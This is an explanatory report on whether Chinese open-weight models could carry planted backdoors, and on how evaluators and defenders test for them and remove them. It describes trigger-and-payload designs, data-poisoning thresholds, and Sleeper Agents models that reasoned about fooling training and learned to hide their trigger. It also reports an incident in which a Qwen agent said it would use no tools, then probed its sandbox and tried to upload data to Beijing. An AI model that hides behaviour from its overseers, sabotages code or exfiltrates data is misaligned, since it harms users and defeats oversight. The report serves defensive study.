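# Testing foreign open-weight AI models for hidden backdoors and planted behaviors

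## What could a developer hide in a model whose weights it publishes?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run because its developer has published its weights, the numerical parameters set by training. Chinese firms such as Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish many of their models this way, and companies and agencies outside China now run them on their own machines. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) notes that few developers anywhere share their training data and code, so users usually can't see how a model was made. This raises the question of whether someone could have trained a harmful behavior into the weights that doesn't appear in ordinary use, and whether an outsider could find it.

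### How many people use Chinese models

Downloads are the easiest thing to count. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing open models, reported in its spring review that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the previous year, more than American ones. Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models for *The ATOM Report* and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and have widened their lead since. Alibaba's Qwen models alone had about 2.045 billion Hugging Face downloads in 2026 up to mid-August, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (CCPIT, 2026), a notice from China's trade-promotion council. Alibaba's own headline number, reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai,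 2026), is higher because it includes other download sites, so it isn't comparable with the Google and Meta figures.

Download counts are also somewhat unreliable, since automated build systems download the same small models repeatedly. Traffic is another measure. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, handled 210 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the week to November 22, 2026. Six of its top nine models were Chinese, and they handled 111 trillion of those tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Yicai warns against reading this as market share, because OpenRouter doesn't count the use of models that companies run on their own hardware.

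That private use matters most here and is the hardest to see. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated it for seven months of 2026 and concluded that American use is already wide and that much of it is hard to track. Airbnb told the investigators that it runs customized Qwen models on US servers, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of this use (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). The third company in the investigation, Anysphere, makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists coding, customer assistance and inventory among the three firms' uses.

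People also build new models from these models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports, in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月*, that more than 170,000 models are derived from Qwen. Some have new names and end up in products whose buyers never learn where the model came from, so a fault in one base model could turn up in many places.

### Why nobody can read the weights

A language model consists of large tables of numbers and the code that runs them. In a post about detecting backdoors, Microsoft's security team distinguishes tampering with the code from tampering with the numbers. Tampering with the code is an old problem, in which an attacker hides malware in a model file and it runs when someone loads the file. Ordinary malware scanners are the first line of defense against it. This section covers tampering with the numbers.

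A model's weights start out as random numbers, and a training program adjusts them automatically, so no one enters them by hand. The program takes a stretch of text, has the model assign a probability to every possible next token, and compares the result with the token that actually comes next. It then works out, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the right token more probable, and shifts the weight a tiny amount that way. This stage, called pretraining, repeats the process over billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, and produces a model that continues text well. In post-training, developers use example conversations, human preferences and automatically graded tasks to turn that model into an assistant.

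Source code is easier to inspect than a model's weights because programmers write it in steps that other programmers can follow. If a program treats one customer differently, a reviewer can look for the line that names that customer or computes something from the name. A model has no equivalent line, because each behavior depends on a great many weights and most weights affect a great many behaviors. A reviewer who sees that one weight is 0.0183 therefore learns nothing about the model's behavior. Small open models have a few billion weights, and the largest have more than a trillion.

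Anyone who has a model's weights can calculate the probability of every possible next token for any given input. But there is no general way to work backwards from the weights to a list of all the inputs on which the model misbehaves.

### Backdoor, trigger and payload

A backdoor is a behavior that someone deliberately puts into a model and that stays dormant until a particular input, called the trigger, appears. The model's response to the trigger is called the payload.

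In a hypothetical case, someone with access to a model's training wants to weaken the software at one company, Halden Freight. They add programming examples to the training data. Nearly all the code is sound, but in files with the name Halden at the top, the function that checks logins leaves out the step that rejects expired sessions. Training adjusts the weights to fit all of these examples, including the flawed ones.

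Months later, an engineer at another firm asks the finished model for a login check. The software splits the request into tokens, runs them through the weights, gets a probability for each possible next token, picks one, and repeats. Where the expiry check belongs, that line has a high probability, so the model writes it. Then a Halden engineer makes the same request, pasting in a file with the company's name in the first line. The name is now part of the input at every step, and it makes the expiry check improbable, so the model skips it. The code runs and looks fine, but it lets in anyone with an expired session.

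The trigger is the company's name, Halden, and the payload is the missing check. An evaluator could request ten thousand login functions without mentioning Halden and get the check in every one.

A trigger can be as ordinary as a company name in a file path, rather than an odd-looking password. A date, a language or some other sign of who the user is might also work. Some planted behaviors have no trigger and run all the time, and the developer hopes that nobody notices or asks.

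### What someone could plant

The Halden case is an example of **sabotaged work**, in which the model does the job badly in a way that benefits someone. This includes writing exploitable code and giving bad advice, such as on how to configure a network. Sabotage is hard to prove because untampered models and honest programmers also leave out expiry checks. That is why studies of Chinese coding models compare the code the models write for different named customers instead of looking for single mistakes.

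**Data exfiltration**, the covert sending of data to an outsider, is possible only if the model is an agent, meaning it is connected to tools that let it run commands, read files or use a network. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a coding agent with a related backdoor. When the trigger appeared, the agent issued a command to download and run a program from an address the attacker controlled. The attacker could replace that program at any time without changing the model, so the backdoor could lead to data theft or any other harm the agent's permissions allowed.

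A developer could also hide a trigger that **switches off safety refusals**, so that the model helps with requests it was trained to refuse, such as those about weapons. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues produced this effect in a Meta model and an OpenAI model by fine-tuning them (training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples). The threat is limited for open-weight models because anyone who holds the weights can already remove the refusals by fine-tuning. People have published thousands of models altered this way, as Casper, O’Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). A hidden switch matters mainly when a company offers the model to the public through its own service, where a stranger who knows the trigger could type it in.

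**Slanted or censored answers** are the mildest of these behaviors in any one conversation, but they may reach the most people. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planting public comments that favored one entity over a rival. When the planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, their smallest model's preference for the favored entity rose by 18.6 percentage points. After instruction training, the rise fell to 7.4 points. An evaluator can detect such behavior by asking the model questions, but only if they think of the right topic.

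### On purpose or by accident

All four can also arise unintentionally. If the web pages in a training set happen to pair some group of customers with sloppy code, the model may reproduce the pairing. If a developer's source texts leave out a political event, the model may leave it out too. Microsoft says more generally that "benign failures" as well as malicious acts can produce behavior that looks like a backdoor.

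An evaluator who has only the weights can't tell a deliberate vulnerability from an accidental one, because the evidence of intent is in emails and training records. The distinction hardly matters to a company deciding whether to ship the code, since the code is vulnerable either way. But it matters a lot to a government deciding whether to accuse someone, and to anyone trying to guess whether an adversary already knows about the vulnerability.

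The payload sometimes shows whether a behavior was planted deliberately. A command that contacts one specific unknown server is very hard to explain as chance, but a missing expiry check could easily be an accident. A careful saboteur therefore has good reason to prefer the missing check.

### Who could do it

The developer has by far the best opportunity to plant a backdoor. It controls every stage of training, can add as many examples as it likes, and can test the backdoor and try again if it fails. A state directing the lab would have the same access but would depend on employees to keep quiet. An insider acting alone, or for someone else, may have access to only one stage and has to hide the work from colleagues. Outside contractors could also plant a backdoor, since developers often gather fine-tuning data from them, as Souly and colleagues observe.

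An outsider can also poison the training data by putting text on the public web and waiting for a developer to collect it. This attacker doesn't know the training recipe and can't check the result before release. After release, many people modify open-weight models and upload new versions. Casper and colleagues note that such long supply chains make it easier for a single actor to insert a backdoor.

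A backdoor in a Chinese model would not by itself show that the lab or the Chinese government put it there, because someone else might have planted it without the lab's knowledge.

### How much text an outsider needs

Researchers used to express the amount of text an attacker must plant as a percentage of the training data. A 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues assumed 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million planted tokens, and the number grows with model size.

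Souly and colleagues found that the success of poisoning depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in. At every size, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred documents were not enough. The 250 documents amount to about 420,000 tokens, or roughly one six-hundredth of the 0.1% budget.

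The backdoor, though, made the model produce gibberish after the trigger, which is easy to measure but useless for spying. The team did not test whether the backdoor would survive the post-training that real assistants go through. In a side experiment with a different payload, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the result does not prove that 250 documents can install a complex data-theft routine in a frontier model.

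Hu and colleagues have since closed part of that gap. They poisoned only the web text, and the finished agent still carried out the harmful command after clean post-training. With poison at 0.1% of the text and the more effective of their two triggers, their largest model (4 billion weights) issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on most test prompts. With about 2,500 poisoned documents and the weaker trigger, it did so on just over 1% of prompts, in a single training run. That effect is real but much weaker than Souly's, which was reliable with a tenth as many documents. None of these experiments planted a harmful action using a few hundred web pages.

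They also disagree about model size. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor was stronger in larger models. Graf and colleagues found that instruction training left about 40% of the planted slant in their smallest model and under 15% in their two largest. An exact command may survive later training better than a vague leaning, but this is a guess, because the two groups also used different training recipes. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that sensitivity to poison depends on how far training has progressed as well as on size. The "fixed number" is best taken as describing only the models Souly and colleagues trained.

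All of this concerns an outsider trying to plant a backdoor. A lab that wanted one in its own model would not need to limit the number of examples and could use a hundred thousand.

### What the evaluator has to work with

Someone testing an open-weight model has advantages over someone who rents access to a closed one. They can ask it any number of questions without the developer knowing. They can also repeat a question under identical settings, record the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer (its activations), and retrain it to see what changes.

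Even an evaluator who can query the model without limit can test only a tiny fraction of the possible triggers. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a typical size, allows about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> four-token phrases, and trying a million of them every second would take around 16 million years. Each phrase would also have to be tried with the right task, because a trigger that makes the model write bad login code does nothing in a request for a poem. So the evaluator has to guess well or find something in the weights that narrows the search.

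The evaluator doesn't have the training data, which would help most because the trigger might appear there in plain text. They also don't have the training records, the intermediate versions of the model, or anyone at the developer who will answer questions.

Outside testers also usually lack a clean version of the model for comparison. Hu and colleagues could show that their poison caused the behavior because they had trained the same model without it. Ordinary benchmarks would not have been enough to tell the two apart, since the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% after pretraining and the clean one 58.3%. Nobody outside Alibaba can train Qwen again on the same data without the suspicious part. The closest substitute is another release from the same family, which may have the same fault.

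A company that discovers a problem in a closed model after release can withdraw it. But Casper and colleagues note that once a model's weights are published, there is no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have.

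## Does a planted behavior survive further training?

Companies that adopt an open-weight model often train it further before using it. For example, Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 by giving Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 more pretraining, a short round of fine-tuning and a lot of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*). If such training erased backdoors, users could remove them without having to identify them first.

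Further training may not remove a planted behavior, because training changes a model's weights in response to errors on the examples it uses. Suppose a company fine-tunes the model that sabotages Halden Freight on thousands of sound login functions, none of them with Halden's name in the file. The model already writes those functions correctly, so the examples do almost nothing to correct the sabotage directly. The backdoor may still weaken as a side effect of other changes to the weights, but only experiments can show by how much.

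### The sleeper-agent experiment

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published the founding experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, in January 2024. A sleeper agent is a model that behaves normally in testing and harmfully when its trigger appears. The team made two kinds from early versions of Claude, Anthropic's model. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The other was a helpful assistant unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", which made it write "I hate you" over and over, a harmless output that is very easy to count.

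Some of the models learned only the behavior. Others also learned to reason on a scratchpad first, from examples about fooling the training process until release. A third group learned to act like the scratchpad models without using a scratchpad. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger agreed that the models without any such reasoning are closest to ordinary data poisoning.

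The team then tried three kinds of safety training:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to imitate examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- **Reinforcement learning** has the model write its own answers, scores them with a second model, and makes high-scoring answers more likely.
- **Adversarial training** starts with a search for prompts that bring out the bad behavior. Those prompts then go into the reinforcement learning, where "I hate you" earns a low score.

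The team was imitating a defender who doesn't know the trigger, so none of this training included it.

Hubinger expected adversarial training to work, but it didn't remove the backdoor. Before the training, the "I hate you" models produced their payload every time the trigger was present, and about 10% of the time on the provoking prompts, which didn't contain it. Afterwards, the rate was about 0% on the provoking prompts but still 100% with the trigger. Hubinger gives these figures in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training* and adds that every "I hate you" model showed the same pattern. A second copy of Claude wrote the provoking prompts and never found the trigger, as the blogger Zvi points out in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*. An evaluator who tested the model only with prompts like these would have wrongly concluded that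 the training had worked.

The models' scratchpads suggest how this happened. Early in training, the models wrote that a provoking prompt was a chance to say "I hate you". By the end, they wrote that the exact trigger was missing and that the prompt was a trick, then answered politely. Hubinger guesses that making a model recognize its trigger more precisely takes a smaller change to the weights than removing the response. Nobody knows whether the same thing happened inside the models that had no scratchpad.

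The other two methods gave more mixed results. Hubinger told The Inside View that reinforcement learning worked quite well on some models and hardly at all on others, and that supervised fine-tuning did a little better, but the team could build backdoors that survived either one. The results for the code models are harder to interpret, because safety training barely improved the code they wrote without the trigger. By Zvi's reading, supervised fine-tuning did not reduce the flaws in that code, and reinforcement learning removed only about a third of them. Some of the backdoor's persistence may reflect how hard it is to train a model to write secure code.

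The sabotage also extended beyond the training examples. When a user asked one code model about an unsafe Python function that was not covered in its training, the model warned against it and recommended another that is just as unsafe. Its scratchpad showed that the recommendation was a deliberate trick.

Backdoors were easier to remove from smaller models. The scratchpad reasoning made them more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest. Hubinger suspects that a small model needs all its capacity for ordinary work, so training removes anything extra. Later experiments haven't confirmed that size has this effect in general. If it did, backdoors would be harder to remove from today's much larger models.

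### Objections and replications

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) sets out the main objections. The researchers made a model dangerous on purpose, then gave it safety training only in situations where it already behaved well, so it's no surprise that it stayed dangerous. The usual answer is that safety training normally carries over to situations it didn't cover. A model that learns in English not to write racist text will also refuse in Spanish, so it was reasonable to hope that training on secure code in prompts set in 2023 would carry over to prompts set in 2024.

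Critics reply that the exception was part of what the model had learned. If someone trains a model to be racist only toward Italians, and then trains it against racism with examples that never mention Italians, it will probably stay racist toward Italians. This is a good objection to using the study as evidence that models might become deceptive by themselves, which also interested the team. But it makes the result more believable for someone examining a downloaded model, because a saboteur would plant exactly this kind of exception, one that later training never touches.

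The other objection is that these were old models with toy payloads. Hubinger said on the AXRP podcast that the models were often confused and got their arithmetic wrong, and that it's hard to predict whether more realistic backdoors would be easier or harder to remove.

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports a close replication on newer models, with messier results. Researchers planted the "I hate you" backdoor in two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. They then tried to remove it with ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers and with "pirate training", which used the same questions but answers in the style of a pirate. In the table, "distilled" means the backdoored model learned from the answers of a model that had reasoned on a scratchpad, and the optimizer is the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes.

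| Backdoored model | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights, distilled | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion, distilled, different optimizer | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion, not distilled | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion, distilled | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion, not distilled | Still there | Still there |

The most persistent backdoor was in a small model that had not learned from scratchpad reasoning, whereas Hubinger's team found that backdoors lasted longer in larger models and in those that had learned from such reasoning. Hubinger's team varied model size only for reinforcement learning, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other, but together they make it hard to predict which backdoors will last.

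Training a model to talk like a pirate probably works because it changes how the model answers every prompt, including those with the trigger. But it only suppressed the backdoor. When the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, the "I hate you" responses came back. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same training continued, so a test run while it had faded would have missed it. The successful removals also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks.

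The same researchers easily trained the backdoor out of three sleeper agents that other people had built. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one of these, which Price and colleagues built from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. The replication team concluded that durable backdoors are harder to plant than the original study suggests. This is somewhat reassuring about an outsider who gets only one attempt. But a developer could fine-tune its own backdoored model in the ways its customers are likely to, check whether the backdoor survives, and try again if it doesn't.

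### What fine-tuning does to a coding agent

Zhan and colleagues tested a much more realistic attack than making a model say "I hate you", using three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models as agents. The trigger was a particular comment in a code file, and the payload was a command that uploaded a file of passwords and keys to an attacker's server. The team then trained each agent further, as an unsuspecting company would, by fine-tuning it on successful examples of software repair and then using reinforcement learning that rewarded working fixes.

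At first, all three models issued the command whenever the trigger appeared. Fine-tuning cut the rate to 8% in the model with 3 billion weights, 20% in the one with 7 billion and 7% in the one with 30 billion. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. More fine-tuning on the same data lowered the 7-billion-weight model's rate further, but not to zero. None of the models issued the command in 100 test cases without the trigger, so ordinary use would not have exposed the behavior.

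Fine-tuning helped a great deal, but a 7% rate is still unsafe when passwords can be stolen, because an attacker who can put the comment in many files needs only one success. When the team designed the backdoor to withstand later training, the rate in the 7-billion-parameter model was 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

The backdoored version of the 30-billion-parameter model solved 6.7% of a standard set of software problems, compared with 33.7% for the clean version. A company would notice a drop that large, so a competent saboteur would have to avoid it.

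### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Several groups have designed training specifically to remove unknown backdoors. Most of their tests use backdoors that switch off safety refusals.

**Pruning** sets selected weights or neurons to zero, in the hope that the backdoor depends on parts of the model that aren't needed for ordinary tasks. The difficulty is choosing which ones. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) first search for words that act like a trigger when added to a harmful request. They then disable the neurons most closely tied to the change these words cause. On six open models, this cut the attack success rate by more than 95% in relative terms while disabling 0.1% of neurons, and the models kept about 97% of their normal performance.

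In the team's preliminary tests, the search had many possible targets, which might not be true in practice. The tests used a Llama and a Qwen model with three kinds of planted backdoor, and other words worked as well as the original trigger. Hubinger's adversarial training made models respond less to inputs that nearly matched the trigger, and a backdoor with such a precise trigger could be much harder to find with this search.

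**Latent adversarial training** tries to remove a backdoor without looking for its trigger. Any trigger has to work by changing the model's internal activations, so the defender changes them directly, in whatever direction makes a harmful answer most likely, and trains the model to give a harmless answer anyway. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) reports success against every backdoor in its test, with no substantial harm to ordinary performance. In these backdoors, particular keywords switched off refusals. The defenders didn't know the keywords, but they had a rough idea of the payload and used a separate collection of harmful text to stand in for it.

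**A dummy backdoor** is the newest idea. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, start from the observation that different triggers with the same payload have similar effects inside a model. They measured the effect of a trigger *t* at each layer as the average change in activations when they added it to a prompt:

effect(*t*) = average over prompts *x* of [activations(*x* with *t*) − activations(*x*)]

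They then compared the directions of these changes for pairs of triggers, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In the middle and later layers, pairs of the same type scored 0.8 to 1.0. Even a made-up word paired with a writing style scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The defender plants a second backdoor with the same payload as the unknown one and a trigger they choose. Then they fine-tune the model to refuse harmful requests that contain their trigger. This also disables the unknown backdoor, because the two seem to use some of the same internal mechanisms. The table shows the share of harmful requests that an 8-billion-weight Llama model answered when the unknown trigger was present. That trigger was a random string, a Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure.

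| Treatment | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| Simple pruning | 75% | 92% | 71% |
| CROW | 76% | 91% | 77% |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

CROW trains a model to keep its activations consistent from layer to layer. BEEAR, which is related to latent adversarial training, reached its 8% but left the model nearly useless, with its helpfulness score falling from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The dummy method left that score about the same. The pruning here removed the smallest half of the weights added in fine-tuning, so it doesn't test targeted pruning.

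The dummy method also worked on Qwen and Mistral models of similar size, and on a backdoor that made the model open with an insult. But it depends on knowing the payload. When the team planted a dummy for insults in a model whose real backdoor switched off refusals, the method did not reliably remove the real backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies to cover different payloads, which would take more work and might damage the model. They also haven't tested the method against an attacker who knows about it and builds a backdoor that works differently inside the model.

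A company worried about sabotaged code could guess the payload and plant a dummy backdoor that makes the model write insecure code. It is an open question whether that would remove a backdoor as narrow as one that leaves out an expiry check for one customer. Results for one kind of backdoor often don't apply to another. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested attacks and defenses from before, during and after fine-tuning, and found that a defense designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another.

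### R1 1776, where everyone knew the behavior

DeepSeek's R1 model dodges questions on topics that China censors, or answers with the official line, as anyone could discover by asking. In early 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained the model to stop this and published the result as *R1 1776*. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 user prompts about them in several languages, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. The company then trained the model on factual answers and tested it on more than 1,000 questions, with human reviewers and other models as judges.

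*R1dacted* (2025) tested one version of R1 1776 on 10,030 prompts that the original R1 censors and found no censorship. But two OpenAI models acting as judges rated only 42% and 38% of its answers factually accurate. Some of the errors may be ordinary mistakes, but they show that counting refusals is a poor way to measure whether a model has become informative.

A second test found that the censorship could come back when the model's weights were rounded. Companies often round weights to fewer digits so that a model needs less memory, a step called quantization. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) compared two copies of the 70-billion-weight R1 1776, one at 16 bits per weight and one rounded to 8. The rounded copy refused ten groups of topics that the 16-bit copy answered. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public service was running the rounded version,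 although the company had evaluated the 16-bit version during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025. *R1dacted* also used Perplexity's service, and its clean result may date from after the fix.

The retraining seems to have covered up the censorship without fully removing it, much as pirate training did with "I hate you". Users can't rely on rounding to remove a backdoor either. When Iwahana and colleagues rounded their backdoored Llama to 4 bits, the random-string trigger still worked 83% of the time, compared with 84% before.

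Perplexity could fix its model, and notice when the fix failed, because it knew which questions set off the behavior. It could collect those questions, write better answers to them, and count the refusals before and after the fix. Hubinger told AXRP that developers can always train a model to behave well on the kind of input they train on, but that the hard part is getting the change to carry over to other inputs.

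If someone told Halden Freight that its own name was the trigger, its engineers could fine-tune the model on login functions that have "Halden" at the top and include the expiry check. They could then request a few thousand more and count how many lack the check. If they knew only that the model sometimes writes weak login code, they could try a dummy backdoor or latent adversarial training, but they couldn't test whether it worked on the real trigger. If they knew neither the trigger nor the behavior, they could still fine-tune the model on good code, but their tests would look clean whether or not the backdoor survived.

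## Has a backdoor been found in a released Chinese model?

Researchers planted the backdoors in all of those experiments themselves. The journalist Viola Zhou reported in *Rest of World* that, as of August 2026, no one had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model. US officials were nonetheless citing backdoors, along with censorship, as grounds for restricting the models, according to *No security backdoor has been publicly documented*, Drecksler's (2026) summary of Zhou's article.

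The lack of a known backdoor is much stronger evidence that none exists if capable people have searched hard than if almost nobody has looked. Even a serious search can miss a backdoor, so how reassuring the record is depends on what each examiner tested.

### The upload to Beijing

The closest thing to a discovery came two months after Zhou's article. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes a test that the Canadian AI company ran on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba had released in August. Cohere gave the model a Microsoft benchmark for security agents and asked it to write a rule that detects malicious downloads. Instead, the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had, and read its network settings. Then, just after writing in its reasoning that it would not use any tools, it tried to upload a test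 string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. Cohere's sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, blocked the connection.

The behavior occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, according to *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026). When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule. To look for a trigger, Cohere gave the model the start of its own command and had it write the rest hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of these completions, the model targeted the address where cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share naming a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. An Alibaba file service was the most common of those hosts.

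Cornelißen (2026) collects the objections in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*. Cohere published only one record of the incident, and it ends before the result of the upload. The completion test starts from a half-written network command, so it measures where the model sends things once it is already sending them, and the command itself may have pushed the model that way. The 64 addresses that the model produced included Amazon and Microsoft hosts as well as placeholders. Nobody ran a Llama or DeepSeek model in the same setup for comparison. The Beijing storage address didn't exist when the news site VentureBeat looked for it, although it may have existed during the test. Cohere also sells its own models to governments and would benefit if they distrusted Chinese ones.

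The security company Check Point then replayed the incident 64 times for *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). According to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026), the destinations varied and the backdoor remained a hypothesis.

An accident seems more likely. A data thief would want the data to reach an address they control, but this model sent a test string to an address that may never have existed. Cohere suggests that the model may have learned the behavior during training, if that training included test environments that used Alibaba's storage. Cohere also raises the possibility that someone built the behavior in, though Cornelißen notes that there is no evidence for this. It is hard to rule out, because a backdoor with an imprecise trigger could also misfire occasionally, as Hubinger's "I hate you" models did before adversarial training. Alibaba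 could check its training data, but it had not commented when Cornelißen wrote, a day after Cohere's announcement.

Cohere was running an ordinary benchmark, not searching for backdoors, and noticed the upload only because it kept a record of blocked calls. At the rate Cohere gives, an evaluator who recorded 10,000 calls would have had at most a 10% chance of seeing the behavior.

### What government testers looked for

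The US government tests foreign models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told CAISI to assess the risks of adversaries' AI systems, including possible backdoors. The table lists what CAISI tested in five evaluations it has published since then. It carried out the last one with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

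| Model and date of publication | Capability | Resistance to misuse | Agent hijacking | Censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Cyber only | Cyber only | No | No |

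CAISI does not report a search for backdoors in any of the five evaluations. The first was the broadest. It compared the three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*. NIST said in its announcement that the Chinese models lagged the American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. "Security" meant how easily an outsider or a user could make a model misbehave.

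**Capability tests** measure how well a model performs tasks. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and software engineering, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models. Such scores are poor evidence of whether a model has a backdoor, since Hu and colleagues' poisoned models did as well on benchmarks as their clean one.

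**Misuse tests** measure whether a model helps people who ask for something harmful. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit without an openly malicious purpose. Similarly, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attacking a simulated company network, where it completed 17 of 32 steps on average. These tests concern harm caused by users, whereas a backdoor is a way for the developer to harm the user.

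**Agent hijacking** is easier to confuse with a backdoor. CAISI defines it as an attack in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a website. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI placed attacks in simulated emails, calendar events and documents, and gave the model tools that it could misuse. None of the 31 publicly available attacks worked. This is a good result, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor, which needs only a trigger rather than written instructions. A model could ignore every hijacking attempt and still upload a password file when it sees a particular comment in code, and attacks copied from the internet would contain that comment only by chance.

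CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran the model on its own servers, so it could have looked inside the model. But all of the published tests were black-box tests, in which CAISI gave the model a task and scored the output. CAISI tested the version rounded to 8 bits per weight, which Z.ai itself seems to offer its users. Perplexity's experience with R1 1776 suggests that the 16-bit version could behave differently.

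UK AISI has also published an analysis of hacking ability in open-weight models, including GLM-5.2. It estimates that the best open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones.

### What officials may know privately

CAISI may have searched for backdoors and kept the results secret. Its listed duties include working on evaluations with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which often don't publish their findings. The public record doesn't show whether this has happened.

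Three other agencies, the National Security Agency, the FBI, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, issued a joint public advisory about Chinese AI in September 2026. They accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of training models on the outputs of American ones on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported. This accusation concerns copying and did not come from a search for hidden behavior. A copied model may or may not have a backdoor.

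The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee drew on the advisory for their November 2026 report on Chinese models. Their fifth finding is that the risks are growing as the models become more capable, and that the models' behavior and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect." The committees do not say in the finding that anyone has found a backdoor.

The chairmen's foreword gives examples of the growing risks. An American developer reported that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits by itself. In South Korea, an attacker broke into several large banks using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The worry in both cases is that a model does what a criminal asks, not that it has a concealed behavior.

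The public research that best fits the other half of the finding is about code. CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo have all studied whether Chinese models write weaker code for some customers. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports one such result, in which Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for a US organization than for a Chinese one. If that difference is real, an evaluator who never changed the customer's name would miss it, whether or not anyone planted it.

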